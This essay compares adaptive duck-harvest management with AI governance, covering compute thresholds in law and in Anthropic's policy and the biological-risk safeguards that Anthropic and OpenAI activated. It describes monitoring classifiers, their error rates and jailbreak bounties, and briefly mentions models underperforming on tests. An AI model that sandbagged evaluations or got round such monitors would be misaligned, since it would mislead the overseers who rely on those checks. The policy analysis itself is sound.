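Every year, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sets the limits within which each state chooses its duck season. It has to, because hunting migratory birds is illegal unless that year's regulations allow it (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Migratory Bird Hunting; 2025–26 Seasons for Certain Migratory Game Birds*, 2025). The Service has mostly monitored mallards, which make up a large share of the ducks that hunters shoot and have traditionally been a good guide to other species.

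### The argument over hunting and mallard numbers

Hunters and conservationists disagreed in the 1960s and early 1970s about how strict the seasons should be, and nobody knew how much hunting affected the number of mallards. Suppose 100 mallards are alive in autumn and 30% would die over the winter without hunting, leaving 70. Hunters shoot 10 of the 100. If hunting deaths are additive, 30% of the other 90 still die and 63 survive. If hunting deaths are compensatory, fewer of the 90 die of other causes, perhaps because each has more food, and 70 survive. In that case a shorter season would mean hunters shot fewer ducks, but no more ducks would survive the winter.

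Researchers developed new statistical methods to settle the question. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* reports that their first results were mixed, with some support for compensation, and that later analyses with more data were still inconclusive. One difficulty is that managers tend to shorten seasons when drought has made ducks scarce, so the effects of hunting and weather are hard to separate in the records.

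By the late 1980s managers were frustrated with the old system. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, write that it lacked well-defined objectives, did not account for uncertain outcomes, and made poor use of the regulations to learn about the effects of hunting.

The alternative came from the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters. In books from 1978 and 1986, they argued that managers can't learn from prior study alone how an ecosystem will respond, and should treat their policies partly as experiments. A working group of federal, state and Canadian specialists began adapting the idea to ducks in 1992. The Service adopted the result, adaptive harvest management, in 1995.

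### From the spring survey to the season

Each spring, pilot-biologists fly over the breeding grounds in Canada and the northern United States and count ducks and ponds. Ponds matter because mallards raise more young in wet years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) puts the largest stock, the mid-continent mallards, at 6.61 million birds in 2024, with a standard error of 0.25 million, and the number of ponds at 5.16 million.

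The Service then chooses from a short list of seasons. These are the options for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration corridors with separate regulations:

| Season | Days | Ducks per hunter per day (mallards) | Expected share of adult male mallards taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 (2) | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 (4) | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 (4) | 11.1% |

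The share is above zero even in a closed season because Canadians would still hunt. The Service controls the season's length but not how many ducks hunters find, so these shares are uncertain. The standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points for the moderate season and 1.6 for the liberal one, while the expected shares differ by only 1.7 points.

To compare the seasons, the Service must forecast how each would affect the population. Jim Nichols, one of the method's founders, said on the DU Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11* that choosing without a model is like letting a monkey flip a coin. *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States* describes the four models the programme long used. Each assumed either additive or compensatory hunting deaths and either strong or weak density dependence, which is how sharply the number of young per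 duck falls as the population grows. More survey flights would give a better count of mallards but wouldn't show which model was right.

The official objective is to maximize the total harvest over the long term, which requires keeping enough ducks alive to breed. A computer works out the best season for every combination of mallards and ponds, allowing for random weather and for the seasons that managers will choose later. When the models disagree, it averages their forecasts according to the weight of each model, which is the probability that managers currently give it. The result is a table that anyone can look up. For 2025, following a liberal season in 2024, it included these mallard counts, in millions:

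| Ponds | Closed | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | up to 4.5 | 4.75–5.5 | 5.75 | 6 or more |
| 5 million | up to 4 | 4.25–4.75 | 5 | 5.25 or more |
| 7 million | up to 3.25 | 3.5–4 | 4.25 | 4.5 or more |

With about 5 million ponds and 6.61 million mallards, the table prescribed a liberal season. That prescription would have changed only if the count had been too high by more than a million birds, or about five standard errors. A more precise survey would have made no difference that year, though it could matter a good deal in a year with 5 million mallards.

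The triggers for closing the season are only partly biological. In 2003 the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When the Service removed Alaskan birds from the count in 2008, it lowered this figure to 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that closed seasons would then be 70% more frequent. It then settled on 4.75 million, which kept the rule's expected performance unchanged. The Service also notes that many of the closures in its table result from the aim of maximizing future harvests and the limited choice of seasons, and aren't needed to protect the ducks in the long run.

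The programme used to set each autumn's season after that spring's survey. It now decides about a year ahead, so the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) informs the 2027–28 season. A drought can therefore reduce the population before the hunting rules reflect it. The Service's simulations suggested that the delay would not greatly affect the programme's performance.

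### How a new survey changes the weights

After choosing a season, managers record each model's forecast of the next spring's population. When the new count arrives, they update the weights with Bayes' rule. For model $i$,

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i \times L_i}{\sum_j w_j \times L_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the old weight of model $i$, and $L_i$ is the likelihood, which is the probability of the new count if model $i$ is correct. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

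In an invented example, two models start with a weight of 50% each. The additive model forecasts 7.0 million mallards and the compensatory model 7.6 million, both with normally distributed errors (standard deviation 0.5 million). The survey estimate is 7.2 million. Up to a constant that cancels, the likelihoods are $e^{-0.08} = 0.92$ for the additive model and $e^{-0.32} = 0.73$ for the compensatory one. The additive model's weight rises to 0.92/(0.92 + 0.73), or 56%. If the next forecasts are 6.8 and 7.5 million and the survey estimate is 6.7 million, the additive model's weight rises to 82%.

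A small change in the models' weights can change which season is chosen. Suppose a liberal season has a long-term value of 70 under the additive model and 100 under the compensatory one, while a moderate season is worth 80 and 88. At equal weights, the liberal season has the higher average value, 85 to 84. The moderate season is better once the additive model's weight passes 55%, so in this example the first survey is enough to change the choice.

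Learning is much slower when the models make similar forecasts. If the two forecasts had been only 0.1 million apart, a survey result that exactly matched the additive model's forecast would have raised that model's weight from 50% to only 50.5%. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) therefore advises managers to use models that predict clearly different outcomes.

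### What thirty years have and haven't settled

The models with weak density dependence in reproduction had a combined weight of 91% in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005), and the figure was the same a year later. If density dependence is weak, a depleted population doesn't produce many extra young per duck, so it recovers slowly and can support less hunting. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011) reports that the change in weights led to a more conservative policy than in the programme's early years.

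The weights did little to settle the original argument over whether hunting deaths are additive. The additive hypothesis had a weight of 58% in 2005, after ten years of comparisons, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *2006 AHM report* (2006) still found the evidence equivocal.

In 2022 the Service replaced the rival mallard models with a single model that estimates the strength of each effect and updates the estimates every year. Managers no longer have to assume that hunting deaths are either fully additive or fully compensatory. The 2024 estimates imply that about 76% of adult males would survive a year without hunting and about 69% would survive a year with a liberal season. If hunting deaths were fully additive, the second figure would be about 66%. The true effect may therefore lie between the two original assumptions, closer to the additive one. But these estimates use data going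 back to 1974, and much of the variation between seasons probably comes from the years before the programme began.

Brett Leach, who coordinates the waterfowl programme at the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission, says every season since 1995 has been liberal, in good years and bad. This lack of variation is the main limit on what managers have learned. In 2024 the Service still had no experience of a moderate or restrictive season under adaptive management, so its harvest estimates for those seasons depend on older data and judgement.

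The programme has corrected some smaller beliefs. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service allowed states to open their seasons about a week earlier and close them about a week later, expecting this to raise the share of mallards taken by about 15%. It now estimates the increase at about 4%. It warns that even here, a reliable answer would require an experiment with controls and random assignment.

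The rule may soon get a real test. Outdoor News (2025) reported widespread talk of restrictive seasons after a dry spring, but the rule prescribed another liberal one. *Waterfowl Season Outlook* (Murphey, 2026) reported that mallards had fallen a further 11% by 2026, to their lowest level since 1993, but still forecast liberal seasons in 2027–28. Its panel blamed several years of drought and argued that water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than hunting does at current levels. That fits the Service's table, which gives ponds a lot of weight, but the outlook comes from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group whose members include many hunters. Another liberal season will also show little about whether a shorter one would help.

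The method sometimes prescribes restrictive seasons instead of liberal ones, as it did in both 2024 and 2025 for scaup, a diving duck with its own model.

### Passive and active adaptive management

The duck programme is passive adaptive management. Managers choose the season that looks best under the current weights, and anything they learn is a by-product. In active adaptive management, they also consider what they would learn from each choice. They might order a restrictive season even when ducks are plentiful, because the additive and compensatory models would then make different forecasts. Hunters would shoot fewer ducks that year, but better seasons later might make up for it.

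A passive calculation treats the weights as fixed. An active calculation includes the likely change in the weights among the consequences of each season, so the computer can compare the value of information with lost harvest.

For mallards, experimenting appears to add little value. Johnson and Kendall (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, found that the passive approach should perform nearly as well as the best active one, given the models, objectives and seasons available. This is a good argument against experimenting on mallards, but it depends on those models. If they are all wrong in the same way, the calculation may understate what an experiment could reveal.

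Active experiments have often failed to get started elsewhere too. In 1997, Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he thought two of those were well designed. Managers and interest groups often saw experiments as too expensive to monitor or too risky for sensitive species, and some researchers and officials saw them as a threat to their existing work.

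Duck managers have struggled to pay even for passive learning. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) says the survey branch's operating funds had fallen 21% since 2015, and the agency had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. During the pandemic, the Service had no mallard counts for 2020 and 2021, so it used its models' predictions instead. It could use those predictions to guide the next season's rules, but not to test the models that produced them.

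An experiment also imposes losses on particular people. If the Service closed the season in one flyway and kept it open in another, hunters and businesses in the first would lose a season to produce knowledge that benefits everyone. Officials in different flyways already disagree about much smaller matters. In 2023, Pacific Flyway officials wanted the option of a three-bird daily limit for northern pintails, while technical staff in the Mississippi Flyway opposed it because pintails were near a record low. The Service introduced the three-bird limit for 2025 after adopting a new population model.

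People's stated aims can also conflict with each other. When the Mississippi Flyway's staff ranked pintail strategies, most states put the one with the fewest closed seasons first. But that strategy would have kept hunting open until the population fell to about 1.0 million, well below the sustainable level of roughly 1.5 million estimated with the new model, and the group had serious reservations about it. Better forecasts can't determine how much future risk hunters should accept for a longer season now. Johnson and Williams had warned in 1999 that unresolved value judgements like this were the greatest threat to the programme.

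South Dakota and Nebraska have tested two-tier regulations, which let hunters choose between a larger bag with limits on each species and a smaller bag of any ducks. This experiment is probably easier to accept because hunters choose for themselves, but it mainly concerns participation in hunting and will provide little evidence on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or replace them.

### When adaptive management can work

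Adaptive management needs decisions that are repeated often. The Service sets a hunting season every year, so it can compare its forecasts with the results dozens of times. An agency deciding whether to build a dam makes that decision once and can compare its forecast with the result only afterward.

The results must also arrive soon enough to affect the next decisions. Mallards can breed at one year old, and managers count them every spring. Setting the rules a year ahead slows this feedback, but it is still much faster than for a fish that takes a decade to mature.

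Errors have to be reversible as well. If the Service allows too much hunting, it can shorten a later season, and mallards have recovered from low numbers before. Managers of northern cod learned their estimates were wrong before they closed the fishery, but the closure lasted 32 years. An AI developer can end a pause in training, as OpenAI did in August 2026, but can't take back weights that others have downloaded. Trying an action to see what happens is a poor way to choose between competing models when an error would be permanent.

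Finally, the system must not change faster than managers can learn about it. Runge and Ashander (2023) studied how to set duck seasons when climate change moves survival and breeding rates away from their historical averages. A model that gained weight by predicting well in the wet years of the 1990s may forecast badly in a drier climate, and its past success will then make managers slower to abandon it. Giving recent surveys more influence would speed up the response but make the weights more sensitive to a single unusual year.

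## Training-compute thresholds in law and company policy

Duck managers can't set a season without first sending pilots over the prairies. A rule based on training compute needs no survey. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a developer can work it out before the model exists. For most language models it is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

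where $N$ is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

Developers have to reserve computing resources well before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. This reasoning appears in the explanatory text of the European Union's AI Act (*Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The amount of compute also doesn't depend on how well anyone tests the model, and a model can't lower it by underperforming. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Training on this scale costs many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities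 and small companies.

### What the legal thresholds require

| Rule | Training compute | What crossing the line requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Rescinded January 2025 |
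| California's SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over $10^{26}$, for developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

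None of these thresholds stops a developer from training or releasing a model. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026), a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can contest the presumption only with evidence about what the model can do. The provider bears the burden of proof, and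 its duties remain if the Commission rejects the evidence. A provider seeking an exemption therefore has to rely on the rough capability tests that the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists training compute as one of several criteria for this decision, along with the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

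The American order of October 2023 set its main threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, which was more than had been used to train any model that existed when President Biden signed it. Both of the order's thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. President Trump rescinded the order before they had much effect, but California and New York kept the $10^{26}$ figure. California's count explicitly includes the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run.

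### Anthropic's effective-compute trigger

Anthropic used compute to decide when to test a model, which is a more modest use than deciding whether the model is dangerous. Its first policy, Anthropic (2023), required new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months.

Effective compute adjusts raw training compute for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a $K$-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the company would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by $K$. Suppose that with last year's methods, a baseline model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP scores 50 on a set of coding and science tasks, and a model trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP scores 60. A new model, trained with better methods and only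 $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, also scores 60. It used twice the baseline's raw compute, but its effective compute is four times the baseline's, so it needs a full assessment.

Nobody can determine a model's effective compute from a training plan, because the calculation requires measuring the model's performance. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen, and tests on which models already score near the maximum can't be used. Anthropic called effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

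Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the testing interval with a safety margin, aiming to set triggers a factor of six below the danger level. In the worst case, a model falls just below the trigger at one test and has grown fourfold by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger level. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and covers that remaining factor in a little under ten weeks. In that time the company would have to finish testing and either strengthen its safeguards or pause training, as the policy required.

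In practice, Anthropic couldn't establish the sixfold buffer. In a review published in October 2024, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to show the buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using existing techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also completed one round of tests three days late, and thought the extra time had made them better.

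Anthropic then dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the time limit. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, a model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities. The second condition used calendar time because the company could not convert those improvements into compute. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

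The current policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. (The policy also has a threshold for the pace of AI progress, but that concerns stronger protections, not the timing of tests.)

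The change makes the schedule easier for the company to keep but harder for outsiders to check. An outsider with the test scores could in principle have verified a fourfold increase, but the company that wants to release the model now judges whether it is "significantly more capable". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. It also argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments that a company won't follow.

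### How the meaning of a FLOP changes

Legal thresholds use raw compute, so they don't adjust when methods improve. Suppose that each year, developers need only a third as much compute for the same performance. After $t$ years, work that once needed $C_0$ needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in $\ln 10 / \ln 3$, or about 2.1 years. Work that needed $10^{26}$ FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP three years later, which is below the lower European threshold.

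It is uncertain how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, in which case a tenfold fall would take 1.7 years. Over three years, the paper's interval gives a fall of between 6-fold and 150-fold. A regulator who wanted to lower the American threshold to account for that fall could therefore defend almost any figure from $7 \times 10^{23}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

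Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of individual innovations and concludes that much of the gain appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply. If this is right, a correction for algorithmic progress estimated from the largest models would be too big for small ones.

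Developers have also found ways to make models more capable after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Legal definitions can count the computing operations used at this stage, as California's does, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for ordinary training. DeepSeek built its R1 model on a base model that had taken about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, about a third of the European threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that after reinforcement learning, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests.

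GPT-5 is a clearer case, because one company trained both models in the comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI was getting better returns from additional training of a smaller model than from a larger initial run. It expected compute to rise again in later models, so the decrease may have been temporary. But a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and not the more capable GPT-5.

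These thresholds do not count compute used at run time. Letting a released model work on a problem for longer makes it more capable without changing its training compute.

Compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The AI Act partly covers this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the total. New York's 2025 bill covered distilled models directly if the developer had spent more than $5 million on compute.

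Almost all of these changes make a model more capable than its raw compute indicates.

### When a proxy parts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines legal rules that use a measurable proxy in place of their real purpose. For example, drivers and police can apply a speed limit of 55 more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". But the limit is overinclusive, because it prohibits some safe driving, and underinclusive, because it permits some dangerous driving. A rule becomes misspecified when its proxy no longer serves its purpose.

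The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the US controls on supercomputer exports in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by speed, and in 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary foreign computers caught up, the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. It made three more increases in 2000, the last to 85,000.

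These revisions kept pace with faster machines but did not account for clusters. By the late 1990s, anyone could link many computers that were legal to export into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, so for nearly seven years the controls burdened American exporters without doing much for security.

Companies may also design products to stay within limits based on a proxy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply. A year later the department restricted the modified chips too, in a rule that took effect less than a week after it was announced. Regulators can therefore close a gap quickly, but only after someone has found it.

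*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that a fixed compute threshold will become both too broad and too narrow. Cheaper hardware brings more developers over the threshold, including developers of unremarkable models, while better algorithms make models below it more dangerous. As an example of how quickly the two can act together, the article cites an image classifier whose training cost fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

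It is therefore unclear whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. It should fall as algorithms improve if the purpose is to catch a fixed level of dangerous ability, but rise as developers use more compute if the purpose is to catch the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the second purpose, and adds that the group of models may change as society adapts to more advanced ones. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but as of July 2026 it was still $10^{25}$.

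The article recommends writing the purpose into the law, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves it, and letting agencies update the threshold quickly. It concedes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. California has adopted part of this advice by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, advising regulators to start mostly with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper notes that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

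Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should not choose safeguards based on compute alone. A false alarm then leads to a notification and some tests, which are less of a burden than a delayed release. The European rule fits this description fairly well, because a provider can argue that its model should not be covered despite exceeding the threshold.

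This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it is less convincing about the dangerous models they miss, since a model below the threshold may never get the closer examination. The Commission's power to designate such models helps only if somebody has already noticed what they can do. A filter whose false alarms do little harm should probably have a low threshold, and the American figure of $10^{26}$ looks high for that purpose.

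### Setting a trigger from earlier models

Most legal thresholds are round numbers set near the compute of the largest training runs at the time. A regulator could instead base the threshold on how a proxy, such as training compute, has tracked a particular dangerous ability in the past. This is useful when the ability takes too much work to test fully before release. For example, a whole industry may work on drawing out a model's biological skills once it is public, and no developer or auditor can match that effort beforehand. But the regulator could extend the trend in the industry's results from the last two generations of models to estimate whether the next is likely to reach a dangerous level of skill.

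In an invented example, three models trained by the same methods used $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, and users eventually got them to complete 10%, 30% and 50% of a set of hazardous laboratory-planning tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute added 20 percentage points. If experts put the danger level at 80%, the trend reaches it at $10^{27.5}$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

The trigger should be lower than that to allow for errors in the predictions. If predictions from the trend have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the regulator allows for 1.67 standard deviations as in the earlier formula, the margin for error is 16.7 points. That lowers the trigger by a factor of about 7, to $4.6 \times 10^{26}$. If the regulator reviews the trigger once a year and algorithms improve threefold in that time, it should also divide the trigger by three, which gives about $1.5 \times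 10^{26}$.

Training cost, a general benchmark score or the demonstrated abilities of weaker models could serve as the proxy instead of training compute. For example, if ordinary users use one model to find security flaws in software, a regulator might presume that its successor can do so too. Regulators could also reward developers for accurate forecasts of what their models will be able to do, since developers know most about their own training methods.

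Three data points are little evidence for such an important trend line, and a model trained by new methods may not follow it. The calculation also assumes that ability grows smoothly with compute. If ability instead jumps once a model can carry out every step of a task, the trend will give little warning. Regulators would have to refit the line whenever results from a new generation of models arrive, as duck managers update their models after each spring's count.

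## Safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

Regulators can use a trend from earlier models to decide which new models need a closer look. Even after a developer has trained and tested such a model, the results may be too weak to show whether it is dangerous. From May 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards three times between them, each time because the developer couldn't show that a new model lacked a dangerous ability.

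### What a rule-out test has to show

A model can fail a dangerous task and still have the ability to do it, so testers who want to rule out that ability usually rely on easier tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses can't guide a novice through the whole process. This argument works well for weak models, but once a model answers the basic questions, testers can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, though they haven't shown that the model has it either.

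How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how many dangerous models the test would catch. Let $p$ be the probability of danger before the test and $q$ the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and suppose it never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 30%, and a test catches 60% of dangerous models. If the test finds nothing, the probability is still about 15%. If the law lets developers release a model unless someone shows that it is probably dangerous, they can release this one without further safeguards. If the law requires safeguards until developers show that the probability is below 5%, they must add safeguards to this model. The same evidence leads to different results because the burden of proof differs. To meet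 the 5% standard, the developer would need a test that catches about 88% of dangerous models.

With a very good test, the burden of proof would rarely matter, because the result would usually be decisive whether the rule required proof of safety or proof of danger. The burden also affects who has a reason to improve the tests. A developer who must prove safety can avoid costly safeguards by finding a better test, while one who may release a model until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to look hard for danger.

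### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic said its stronger protections, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, were required both for models that had reached the relevant capability threshold and for models it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the example of a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh making a much more destructive weapon.

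In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group, 42% for people using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using the more capable Claude Opus 4. The "uplift", or ratio to the internet group's score, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

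Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but the company thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The test was also much better suited to ruling danger out than to confirming it. When the internet group scores 25%, even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic had an alternative criterion based on raw uplift.)

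The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out danger and scores above 80% as pointing to ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the trigger of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Everyone in the planning exercise made critical errors, whether or not they used Claude. It remained unknown whether a better plan on paper would help anyone make a weapon.

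Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks, 55% and 64%, were also in the undecided range. Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3 for that model, mainly because its other results were less worrying. In both cases, therefore, Anthropic relied on a good deal of judgement as well as the numerical limits.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company switched on for Opus 4. Separate language models called classifiers check users' prompts and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations from some of this blocking. It also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat the safeguards. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast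 data can leave its systems, so a thief would struggle to copy the very large weight files unnoticed.

The safeguards blocked some legitimate requests and used what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing. It probably helped that, after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to protect its next top model this way even if it hadn't established that it needed to. The safeguards were therefore ready when the test results were unclear.

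Anthropic also had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in its 2023 policy to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

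Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its users. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

OpenAI reasoned partly from the trend across its models. It considered its earlier models to be on the cusp of High already, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. OpenAI considered these small gains together, because a company that reacts only to jumps of ten points will never react if every model gains three, even after ten models have gained thirty points in total.

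On virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though they all beat the average human expert. It corrected faulty laboratory protocols better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

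OpenAI also had people without a biology background take quizzes about producing two biological agents. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI tested whether the benefit exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Such high values are fairly strong evidence that the benefit was smaller than that, but it could still have been moderate. OpenAI ran the exercise to check its safeguards, and the novices used a version of the product made for release, so the results are little evidence of what the model could do without those safeguards.

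OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that people could misuse. A classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second, slower model checks whether their content is dangerous. Human reviewers can ban users. The company was preparing a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

OpenAI published some figures on how this affects legitimate users. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was safe. Harmless conversations probably make up a much larger share of the flags in ordinary use, because very few users want to make a weapon. Suppose 100 out of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 84 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless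 ones.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the release, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls its policy calls for at this level. Soon afterward, in its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI also applied the High rating to gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence.

### The zone of ambiguity and the laboratory trial

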